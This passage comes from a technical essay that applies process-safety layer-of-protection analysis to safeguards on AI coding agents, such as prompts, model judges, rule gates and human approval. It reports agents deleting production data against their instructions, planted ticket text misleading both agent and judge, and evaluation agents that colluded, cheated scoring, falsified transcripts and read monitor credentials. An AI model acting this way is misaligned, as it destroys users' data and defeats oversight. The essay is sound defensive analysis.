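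10 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year

which appears to meet the target exactly. There is no margin, so the expected frequency of losses is ten times too high if even one of the four safeguards does not deserve its factor.

### Where a demand frequency comes from

Bridges and Casarez want every plant to keep records that support the frequency of each initiating event. If that frequency rises, so does the risk, just as if a layer had failed. For an agent, the frequency is tasks per year multiplied by dangerous calls per task. Ten demands a year could mean 10,000 tasks, with one dangerous call per thousand tasks. If the company triples the agent's workload, it should expect thirty demands a year, even with the same safeguards.

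The best source is a log of every tool call, kept where the agent cannot edit it. Because the log includes harmless calls, it gives the rate of harmful calls as well as their number. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions and reports 1,372 episodes that damaged a system, about one for every fifteen sessions. These episodes include many kinds of damage, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent tries to delete a production database. The agent's own account cannot replace the log. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

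Even a perfect log leaves the true rate uncertain when events are rare. If the company counts ten attempted deletions in a year, the true rate could plausibly be from about five to eighteen a year. If it counts none in a year, the rate could still be as high as three a year, at 95% confidence. After only one month with none, that limit is 36 a year.

Blocked calls are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's judge refused at least one call in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the judge refused 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, false alarms alone would cause a refusal in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 calls. An agent that retries can also turn one demand into several refusals, and the count omits demands that the judge misses.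 Somebody has to read the blocked calls and mark those that would have caused the accident.

Incident records are the weakest source for estimating frequency because they lack a denominator. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild. Most of the others are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also separates real harm from demonstrations. Its example of real harm is a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions. In the first catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. More agents, more dangerous agents or more diligent reporting could each explain the rise.

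Incident records may also reflect an early account of events. The OECD's incident monitor lists significant data loss in its entry for PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), although Railway recovered the data. Records are more useful for finding causes the analyst had not considered. The catalogue has 25 cases in which an agent acted on the wrong environment, file path, recipient or amount, and 27 in which it went beyond its task.

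A company with less than a year of its own logs can probably estimate its demand frequency only to within a factor of ten, at best. If the maintenance agent actually made 100 attempts a year, the same four safeguards would allow one loss in a hundred years.

### What reviewers found after Buncefield

British fuel companies had more experience to draw on but still made serious errors in calculations of this kind. After the Buncefield explosion, the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gave its laboratory 15 analyses of tank overfilling. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, reviewed seven in detail and tabulated data from all 15. Because they took the companies' descriptions at face value, they could find errors of reasoning more easily than errors of fact. They concluded that most of the analyses needed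 significant improvement.

Many of the analyses failed to show that their layers were independent. The same level gauge or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer. One company, Company G in the review, listed a failure of the tank gauging system as a cause of overfilling, then took credit for alarms from that same system. It also listed an operator's failure to monitor the tank as a cause, then relied on an operator to respond to those alarms. Chambers and colleagues judged that the company's layers had too many components in common to be effective.

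Independence was also a problem in estimating how often causes occur. Company A received 14 shiploads of ethanol a year. To estimate how often a ship would arrive with too much, it multiplied 14 by the probabilities of excess fuel on board (0.001), a mistaken check by a third party (0.001), and an operator failing to notice during the transfer (0.1). The result was about one event in 700,000 years. This calculation assumes that the three errors are independent, and the company may have counted the same operator again as its first protection layer.

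Company A's figures also imply that the tank would have less room than expected in one delivery in a million. Company B used a formal method for estimating human error that accounted for site conditions, and concluded that operators would miscalculate the room in 4.8% of deliveries, or about nine times a year. The two companies defined the error slightly differently, but that can hardly explain a factor of 48,000. The reviewers found Company B's estimate reasonable and thought Company A's frequencies were too low.

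Some companies took credit for things that were not protection layers. Company G included a factor of 0.2 for staff training and another of 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, which together reduced the calculated risk tenfold. The reviewers suggested removing both. Company B put the chance that nobody would notice an overflow at 0.019, but that figure relied on two detectors it had not yet installed. Without them, the reviewers allowed no figure below 0.75.

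Analysts usually assigned alarm hardware and operators a failure probability of 0.1 each, copied from a table in the standard without evidence from the site. Only one of the 15 analyses tested how sensitive its conclusion was to its assumptions, and it varied only one assumption. None explained how the analyst had identified the causes. The four values of 0.1 in the database example are also round numbers that nobody has yet justified.

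### Seven attributes of a protection layer

The Center for Chemical Process Safety has proposed seven attributes that a safeguard must have to count as a protection layer. Primatech's note defines them, and they apply to software with little change.

Independence rules out shared supplies as well as shared sensors. If a power cut is the cause, no safeguard that needs the same power supply counts. If one fault can disable two layers, Primatech credits only one of them, and the cautious choice is to credit the one more likely to fail.

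Functionality means that the layer can stop the accident in time, under real conditions and in every mode of operation. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, which would have protected PocketOS if the agent had used the dashboard. The programming interface had no delay until Railway added one after the incident. A person watching a log cannot react in time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

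Integrity means that the layer achieves its claimed failure probability, given its design and management. Reliability means that it keeps working as specified over a stated period. A rule gate with an excellent list of rules may have good integrity while it is running, but its reliability is poor if it crashes every few days. Ed Marszal of Kenexis says the numerical credit for a layer covers only two of the seven attributes, and he requires the other five as well.

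A layer is auditable if people can check periodically that it works and that somebody maintains it. The two check valves in the refinery example failed this test. When the layer is a person's response, Bridges and Casarez require records of drills. A failure probability of 0.1 requires records showing that people responded correctly and in time in 90% of cases.

Access security covers the locks, passwords and procedures that prevent accidental or unauthorised changes to the layer. In a chemical plant these guard against people, but here they must also stop the agent from changing the layer. Management of change is a formal process for reviewing, documenting and approving modifications before they take effect. For an agent's safeguards, these modifications include a new version of the model behind the judge, even if the supplier installs it and the company changes no settings.

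### Why the agent's own restraint earns no credit

The rule about control systems excludes the system prompt from the calculation, for the same reason that an alarm does not count if it relies on the stuck gauge. Primatech also applies the rule to people, so an operator's response does not count if that operator's error started the sequence.

In the database example, the sequence starts when the agent mistakes the production database for a test copy. An instruction never to delete production data has no effect, because the agent has identified the data as test data. Safety training, a reminder to double-check and a request to review its own plan all depend on the same faulty judgement. So does an instruction to ask for permission when in doubt, because the agent won't ask unless it recognises that it might be wrong. Human approval can be a separate layer only if the surrounding program pauses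 the call whether or not the agent requests approval.

A good prompt can still reduce the risk, but the demand frequency already includes its effect because the company's log records calls the agent made with the prompt in place. If the log shows ten attempted deletions, the prompt has already failed ten times, and multiplying by 0.1 would count its benefit twice. The company can measure the prompt's effect by running the same tasks without it in a sandbox. If the attempts rise from ten to a hundred, the prompt prevents nine out of ten, but the formula should still use ten. Without the factor for the prompt, the example gives one loss in a hundred years.

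The PocketOS incident is weaker evidence against prompts as safeguards than it seems. Crane points out that the agent had been given written safety rules and violated them. But the rule the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and its wording did not cover the deletion, which was a web request to Railway. Incident reports also leave out the cases in which a prompt prevented a deletion.

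The rule is less decisive for planted instructions, because the cause is then outside the agent. The agent's trained resistance to such instructions might earn some credit, but it should not reduce the calculated risk by more than a factor of 10, by analogy with the limit on control systems.

### Screening the four safeguards

The result of a screening depends on how the company installed each safeguard. Suppose the judge is a second copy of the agent's model and reads only the user's request and the proposed command. The rule gate checks commands against a list of forbidden database commands, which is stored in the agent's project folder. The approver is the engineer who assigned the task, and sees the text of the command and the agent's explanation.

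| Attribute | System prompt | Model judge | Rule gate | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fails: acts only through the mistaken agent | Doubtful: a copy of the model may make the same mistake | Passes: blocks listed commands whatever the agent believes | Doubtful: the engineer relies on the agent's explanation |
| Functionality | Fails: cannot stop a call that the agent has sent | Doubtful: the command may not show which database it affects | Fails: the list omits deletions through the cloud provider | Passes only if the call waits for an answer |
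| Integrity | No separate value: its effect is in the demand frequency | 0.1 is plausible but untested on this scenario | 0.1 is unproven: depends on which commands agents use | 0.1 looks far too low |
| Reliability | Doubtful: may drop out of the model's input in a long task | Fails if calls go ahead when the judge does not respond | Passes if calls stop when the gate crashes | Doubtful at night and when the engineer is busy |
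| Auditability | Partial: tests apply only to the model version tested | Passes: staff can replay recorded commands | Passes: staff can replay recorded commands | Partial: needs realistic drills |
| Access security | Fails if the agent can edit its instructions | Passes if the agent cannot change the judge's settings | Fails: the agent can edit the list | Fails if the agent can switch approval off |
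| Management of change | Fails if anyone can reword it without review | Fails if the supplier can replace the model unannounced | Passes if a second person reviews every change | Fails if nobody reviews changes to the approver's workload |

The entries for integrity draw on an Anthropic-commissioned study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of them, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own data. Still, a failure probability of 0.1 for human approval would need very good evidence from the company's own drills.

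None of the four safeguards passes every test as installed, so the company cannot yet claim a factor of 0.1 for any of them. The rule gate is probably the easiest to repair. The company can move the list somewhere the agent can't write to, extend it to cover requests to the cloud provider, and then test the gate against recorded commands. The judge needs a different model and a rule that stops the call whenever the judge doesn't answer. The approver needs to see what the command affects, from a source other than the agent. The safeguards may still share a hidden cause of failure after the company repairs each one separately.

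No wording can make the prompt a protection layer in this scenario, but the company should keep it because removing it could raise the number of demands. Similarly, the refinery worksheet lists the two untested check valves as safeguards but leaves them out of the multiplication.

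## Trace what the layers share

Suppose the company fixes the problems that the screening found in its model judge, rule gate and approval step. Each check is now much better, but a single wrong label can defeat all three.

The agent's job includes deleting disposable test copies, so the gate cannot block every deletion. It tells production databases from test ones by looking them up in the company's asset inventory, which labels each database "production" or "test". The judge and the approving engineer receive the same label along with the command. Suppose an engineer promotes a test copy to production and forgets to change its label. The agent, which also consults the inventory, proposes to delete the database, and every check allows it.

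With ten attempted deletions a year and three checks that each miss one in ten, the calculated frequency was one loss in a hundred years. But if a wrong label causes one of those ten attempts, that attempt passes all three checks unless the engineer recognises the database. The company should therefore expect to lose its data about once a year if the engineer doesn't recognise it.

### Five questions for every layer

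An analyst can find many causes of this kind by listing, for every layer, what it reads, what it runs on, what configures it, what authorises it and what updates it. The agent needs a column too, because a layer offers no protection if it shares the cause of the agent's mistake. "Authorises" covers the accounts and keys a layer needs, and anything that could be used to switch it off. The analyst then marks every entry that appears in more than one column (in bold here).

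| | Agent | Model judge | Rule gate | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | **Maintenance ticket**, **inventory**, server files and logs | **Maintenance ticket**, **command**, **inventory** | **Command**, **inventory** | **Command**, **inventory** |
| Runs on | Supplier A's model, **agent program** | Supplier B's model, **agent program** | **Agent program** | The engineer's attention, **agent program** |
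| Configured by | **Operations policy**, as the system prompt | **Operations policy**, as the judge's instructions | **Operations policy**, as rules | **Operations policy**, as a list of calls that need approval |
| Authorised by | Maintenance account, which can read the **secret store** | Key in the **secret store** | Administrator password in the **secret store** | The engineer's own login |
| Updated by | Supplier A, **platform team** | Supplier B, **platform team** | **Platform team** | **Platform team** |

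Seven entries appear more than once. A shared entry can cause this accident only if its failure lets the deletion through. A crash of the agent program would not, because no command would run, but a bug in the function that passes commands to the checks could skip all three. Every check also has to read the command, and a command that runs a script may show only the script's name. Anthropic instructs its judge to evaluate what such a script would do. The secret store, where the company keeps passwords and keys, is more worrying. An agent that can read it could find the password for changing the gate's rules, so moving the rules out of the project folder protected them less than it seemed to.

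An analyst can easily miss a shared dependency by stopping the trace too early. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) describe two reviewers that query separate programming interfaces, both of which draw on one database. Their measure, the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of underlying faults that can reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If both reviewers must approve, an analyst who stops at the interfaces will calculate a cut of two, but tracing back to the database reduces it to one. He and Yu prove that discovering more shared ancestry can lower the cut or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. They therefore treat an unknown connection as a shared one. They also want the analyst to state which kinds of fault the count covers, since every trace has to stop somewhere.

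In the database example, a deletion goes ahead only if all three checks allow it. All three read the same label from the inventory, so one wrong label can defeat them all. The cut is therefore one fault, and it would still be one with ten checks that read that label. The cut doesn't measure how likely the fault is. Process engineers estimate the effect of shared causes with a beta factor, but they need to know which causes it should cover.

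Some sharing is very hard to trace. In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), He and Yu point out that reviewers with different identities may share training data, architectures, document collections or tools. A company can find out which tools two models call, but usually not what data the models' suppliers trained them on.

### A prompt and a check on the same action

Builders often count a prompt that forbids an action and a runtime check on the same action as two layers. This pair is now very common. In August 2026, Anthropic made runtime checks by a model judge the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so anyone on those plans who writes "never delete production data" into a project's instructions probably has both. The prompt doesn't count as a layer if the agent's own mistake starts the accident. But if an attacker plants an instruction, either the prompt or the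 check might stop the attack, so it matters whether they can fail together.

Suppose the attacker adds a comment to a maintenance ticket, claiming that the orders database moved last week and that somebody should delete the old copy. An agent that accepts the comment as true treats the data as no longer in production, so deleting them doesn't appear to conflict with its prompt. A judge that reads the same comment can make the same mistake and treat its rule as irrelevant, even if it uses a different model and the rule is perfectly worded.

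Anthropic's design separates the layers by keeping the comment away from the judge, but this separation can break down when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's request, so a task that came from an attacker looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the judge when an agent hands over a task, and again on the second agent's actions before the results go back.

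OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. Its reviewer, also a model, receives the planned action together with recent context, which may include whatever misled the agent. Still, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% when the tests also include destructive deletions and data tampering, though they attribute most of the misses to actions that were not serious enough to block. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

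A judge that sees less text also has fewer facts. One remedy is for the surrounding program to query the database itself and give the judge the number of writes the database received in the past month. The program should pass on only that number, because free text from the database could also contain planted instructions.

An incomplete policy can also defeat both layers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's judge reads CLAUDE.md, the same project instructions that the agent loads, so a line such as "never force push" guides both. A rule that nobody thought to write is therefore missing from both. PocketOS's rule covered destructive git commands but not requests to the cloud provider, so a judge with no other source of rules would have had no more reason to block such a request than the agent had to avoid making it. Claude Code's judge does have other sources, including a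 built-in rule against mass deletion of cloud storage. A company can accidentally remove such built-in rules if it writes its own list of blocked actions and leaves out the entry that stands for the defaults, because the new list then replaces the built-in one.

Asking a second engineer to write the check from the same policy may not help much. Studies cited by He and Yu found that separately written programs often failed together because of shared specifications and difficult inputs. It is better to start from the database and list every way to destroy it, including using the provider's dashboard or programming interface and closing the company's account. The engineer can then write the check against that list without consulting the prompt.

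A judge that uses the same model as the agent still offers some protection if it runs in a separate call. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent is under pressure to complete its task and may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The reviewer avoids that pressure but shares the agent's blind spots, so it should be more useful against overeager behaviour than against honest mistakes. Another supplier's model may help, though different models make many of the same errors. A program that counts recent writes to a table does not depend on how any model interprets the table's name.

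The prompt and the check can also fail together if both are in the project folder, because an agent trying to get past a failing step can rewrite both. Anthropic has Claude Code's judge ignore judge settings in the repository, since a checked-in file or a build step could otherwise add its own exceptions. The judge does read a project's CLAUDE.md, which is normally in the repository too, so a company that relies on that file should control who and what can edit it. Outside the repository, a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's ordinary block rule, but nothing can override the deny rules in centrally managed settings, which run before the judge.

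A related mistake is to count two safeguards when one can waive the other. Codex works in a sandbox, and its reviewer decides on requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of developer documentation, the reviewer does not give the agent more folders to write to or enable network access. But the sandbox no longer confines an action the reviewer has allowed to run outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. For a deletion that can happen only outside the sandbox, multiplying the two failure probabilities would understate the risk, because a mistake by the reviewer is enough to let it through.

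### Reviewers that share evidence

Several reviewers can agree because they all saw the same corrupted input, and to an observer their agreement looks like corroboration. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns of the same effect among agents built on similar models. A simulation by He and Yu examined the problem in quorums, which are groups of reviewers that authorise an action if enough of them approve it.

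The simulation uses 1,000 invented tasks, half about infrastructure, such as deleting a database replica, and half about company policy. In 450 of them, the proposed action is unsafe. Each simulated reviewer errs at random with a set probability, which rises sharply if a fault has corrupted its evidence. The simulation doesn't use any language models. It mainly compares groups of three reviewers that have either the same model or different models, and either one shared source of evidence or three separate ones. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that each group authorised when one source was corrupt.

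| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Simple arithmetic comes close to these results. Give each reviewer with corrupt evidence a 90% chance of approving wrongly. If all three share that evidence, the probability that at least two approve is

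3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

and the probability that all three approve is 0.9³, or 0.729. With separate evidence, only one reviewer has the 90% chance of error. If each of the other two errs 4% of the time, at least two approve in about 7% of cases and all three in about 0.1%.

The simulation therefore shows what follows from its assumptions, and real reviewers may behave differently. Using different models brings no benefit in the table because He and Yu left out faults that a whole model family shares. If they had included such faults, three copies of one model would have done worse, even with separate evidence. The assumption about corrupt evidence is more believable, since a reviewer whose evidence shows that a database has no users has little reason to object to deleting it. The results for unanimous approval are the most relevant to the company's stack, where any one check can block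 a deletion. Even when approval must be unanimous, reviewers who share evidence let through almost three-quarters of the unsafe actions.

Adding reviewers with the same evidence made the simulated results slightly worse. A single reviewer with corrupt evidence authorised 96.2% of unsafe actions, while groups of five and seven, deciding by majority, authorised all of them. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. He and Yu also prove that adding members cannot raise the cut if the required number of approvals stays the same, because any group of reviewers that could authorise the action before can still do so.

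Separate evidence also makes faults easier to notice. Under the two-of-three rule, reviewers using the same model disagreed in about 26% of cases when they shared evidence and in 91% when they did not. A company that records every check's verdict can investigate the disagreements, but it gets no warning when all the checks give the same wrong verdict.

He and Yu have also written 120 tasks for testing real models, but they have not yet run them. One task involves a proposal to delete a copy of an orders database. Three queries are running on the copy, although the monitoring service reports none. Network records and the database's own status both show the activity. If every reviewer receives the monitoring service's figure, they all have the same false reason to approve. If each receives a different source, two have good evidence for rejecting the deletion, but nobody knows yet how reliably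 real models would act on that evidence.

In a follow-up, *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) give no weight to the number of agents that agree. They describe a database on three servers whose main server stops answering queries. If it has crashed, another server should take over. If it is still working but a network fault has cut it off, a takeover could leave two servers accepting conflicting changes. Ten agents looking at the same unanswered query cannot tell which has happened. They may be able to tell from signals that travel by separate physical paths, such as a management connection outside the main network or the record of which server is in charge. Each source signs its readings so that an agent cannot forge them, but a misconfigured sensor can put a valid signature on a wrong reading.

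Discussion between reviewers also reduces their independence. He and Yu calculate the effective number of reviewers as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. In He and Yu's mathematical model, each round of discussion pulls opinions closer together, until the five are worth little more than one. It therefore seems sensible to collect each reviewer's verdict before showing it the others' arguments.

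Strict rules about evidence can also block useful work. In a pilot with five models and 40 cases, He and Yu's verifier blocked every unsafe action but also blocked the repair in all 19 cases that needed one. When the evidence is ambiguous, their later design takes more readings, which cannot change the system, before it refuses or asks a person.

For the maintenance agent, the easiest improvement is probably to give the checks different evidence. The gate could count recent writes through its own read-only account, and the approval page could show the cloud provider's record of which applications use the database. A wrong inventory label would then affect only the agent and the judge. The new sources can also be wrong. For example, the gate would classify a production database as unused if nobody had written to it for a month. The new sources also belong in the matrix because they may depend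 on the inventory themselves. If a script copies the provider's application names from the inventory, the engineer is still relying on it.

### Shared causes in reported incidents

Reports of real incidents suggest that agent failures usually involve weaknesses in several places. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) analysed 62 incidents, mostly from the public AI Incident Database and accounts by vendors and researchers. They classified the incidents by four levels of control: the individual agent, groups of agents, human supervision, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. They call these levels layers, but each contains many safeguards. They found weaknesses at more than one level in 51 incidents (82%), and the average incident involved 2.61 levels.

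For the initial coding, Claude Opus 4.8 extracted features from 363 candidate reports twice, using two wordings of the same instructions, and fixed rules converted the features into levels. The first author settled disagreements. Agreement between the two passes was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.643 when GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another supplier, applied the original instructions. Settling the new disagreements added 13 incidents that the earlier process had excluded, though Telukunta and colleagues later removed one of them. The high agreement between the two Claude passes therefore did not mean that they had found all the relevant incidents.

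Each incident also has a primary level, the earliest at which a working control would have interrupted the sequence. This rule assigns 52 of the 62 incidents (84%) to the individual agent, which exaggerates the agent's share. If an engineer approves a deletion that tighter permissions would have prevented, the incident counts under the agent, and the failed approval counts only as secondary. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge the bias and put more weight on the secondary levels. Human supervision was a secondary level in 36 of the 52 incidents, and operations in 43.

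The secondary levels are less reliable, however. The two suppliers' models produced lists that overlapped by only 17% on average, so other coders might get a figure well below or above 82%. Incident databases also have a selection effect, because an accident that several safeguards could have stopped is recorded only if all of them failed or were missing, even if they failed independently. To detect a common cause, researchers would need to know how often each safeguard fails alone, but the databases mostly omit cases where another safeguard prevented the harm.

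An incident in July 2026 is better evidence of a shared cause. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation and intended its agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found that they could communicate through a shared internal service. METR, an independent evaluator, counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had separate sandboxes, but a dependency matrix would have shown the same service in every agent's column.

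The agents' reasons for misbehaving were also related. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. METR found that by working together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An analyst who multiplies one agent's estimated rate of dangerous attempts by the number of agents would miss this, because the attempts can happen together and what one agent learns from a failure can help the next one succeed.

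The records were not independent of the agents either. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained entries the agents had falsified, though always on a small scale. If a judge, an approver and an investigator all rely on one transcript, it can mislead all three, as the inventory misled the company's checks. METR's findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

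The agents also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The company in the database example has a similar weakness as long as its maintenance agent can read the secret store that holds the rule gate's administrator password.

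## Build layers that do not rely on a model's judgement

The company could tell the maintenance agent not to use the rule gate's password, or have a judge watch for attempts, but both depend on a model making the right decision. Removing the agent's access to the secret store avoids that dependence. Ordinary software offers several such safeguards, which work the same way whether the agent has made a mistake, obeyed a planted instruction or invented a good reason. Most depend instead on people keeping settings and lists correct.

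### Credentials, sandboxes and network limits

A credential is a password, key or token that identifies an account to a server, which checks the account's rights at every request. Withholding the right to delete databases is simple if the agent never needs it, but the maintenance agent needs it to delete test copies.

The company can keep production and test databases in separate accounts at the cloud provider, and give the agent the right to delete only in the test account. The provider then allows or refuses a deletion based on which account holds the database, even if the inventory labels it wrongly. But if an engineer promotes a test copy to production without moving it, the agent will be able to delete customers' data, and the engineer may well have forgotten to change the label too.

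It is also safer if the agent never holds the credential. A small program outside the agent's reach (a tool service) can hold it and accept only a few kinds of request, such as "delete database 41". The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so the company has to consider every credential the agent can reach, including those nobody meant to give it.

Restricted credentials depend on the provider's access-control software and on every administrator who can widen the agent's rights. They also don't prevent harm that the agent can do within those rights. For example, an account that cannot delete a table may still be able to overwrite every row in it.

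A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own disk, so a command to erase everything erases only that disk. A container is lighter but shares the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A firewall outside the sandbox can block all network traffic except to listed addresses. If the tool service is the only address on the list, the agent can't use a stray token for the cloud provider, because it has no route to the provider.

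Any service that a sandboxed agent can still reach is a weak point. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had separate sandboxes, but they could all exchange messages through one internal service. A list of permitted addresses also doesn't check the content of what is sent to them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. Adding the cloud provider's address to the list would create a similar problem, since one address often accepts requests both to list databases and to delete them.

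### Rule gates

A rule gate can tell those requests apart because it checks the request itself. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes a gate with 174 rules, each a pattern to match against the text of the proposed action. The gate uses no model output, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. But matching text is a poor way to predict what an action will do. A rule against the words DROP TABLE will miss a command to run tidy.sh, even if that script contains them. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, Yang's gate missed about half of the dangerous actions in areas its rules did not target.

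A gate is stronger if it permits only listed calls. This is practical when the agent acts through a few tools with named arguments instead of an unrestricted command line. The company's gate could query the database for recent writes, allow a deletion only if there have been none for 30 days, and block the call if the query fails. The gate would still share a host machine and a tool service with the other checks. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime that polices tool calls, assumes that the host application and the enforcement code are trustworthy. It also offers no guarantee about how an outside service behaves after the runtime has authorised a request.

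Writing rules by hand for every task takes a lot of work, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them. The model reads the user's request and lists the tools and argument values that the task needs, and a fixed program blocks every call that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model proposes new rules. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the new rules might permit messages to that name only. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, then checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. If they do, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once.

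Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was in place. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed almost as many tasks as before. The agent and the rule-writing model were both GPT-4o.

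In these tests the approver accepted every widening of the rules, so the 1.0% result depended heavily on the model that wrote the rules and is weaker evidence for the fixed part of the design than it appears. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in a tool result could lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules, and the solver prevents this only if somebody refuses the change. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the updates there widened the rules, so the reviewer's workload was fairly small.

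Progent would do much less to prevent the maintenance agent's own mistakes. Given the request "delete the old test copy", the rule-writing model might consult the same inventory and write a rule that permits the wrong deletion.

### Tracking where data came from

Progent checks what a call contains, while information-flow control also checks where the contents came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data take the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is. Before each call, a fixed program checks that no untrusted data influenced the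 decision to take a consequential action, and that every recipient may read what the call would send.

A language model mixes its inputs in ways that nobody can trace exactly, so once it has read one untrusted email, everything it proposes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name, which is enough to forward the contents. If the planning model needs to know something about the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and returns an answer, which the design can restrict to yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let such an answer influence a consequential action, because one bit is unlikely to carry a planted instruction. That seems too permissive for deletions. If the question is whether a ticket says the old copy is safe to delete, an attacker who can edit the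 ticket could get the copy deleted just by making the answer yes.

CaMeL separates planning from data more strictly. One model writes a complete program from the user's request before seeing any data. A second model, without tools, processes the data, and an interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call. *SPA* (2026) notes that FIDES keeps one combined label for everything the planner has seen, whereas CaMeL tags each value with its origin and permitted recipients. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a CaMeL program runs, but cannot add steps to it.

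Agents complete fewer tasks under these restrictions. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

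With the checks on, no attack succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without them. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But a company that adopts FIDES usually has no checks beforehand, and compared with that starting point, the average completion rate over the four groups of tasks falls from 84% to 50%. Some of these failures are intended, since many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A better model also raises the completion rate. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

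*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, it cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Older models account for most of that improvement. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5% against Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5.

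For the strongest models, these benchmarks show CaMeL's drawbacks more clearly than its benefits. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 needs no such protection, because attackers who adapt have broken every frontier model included in large-scale tests. CaMeL's main advantage is that it should also stop attacks that no benchmark contains.

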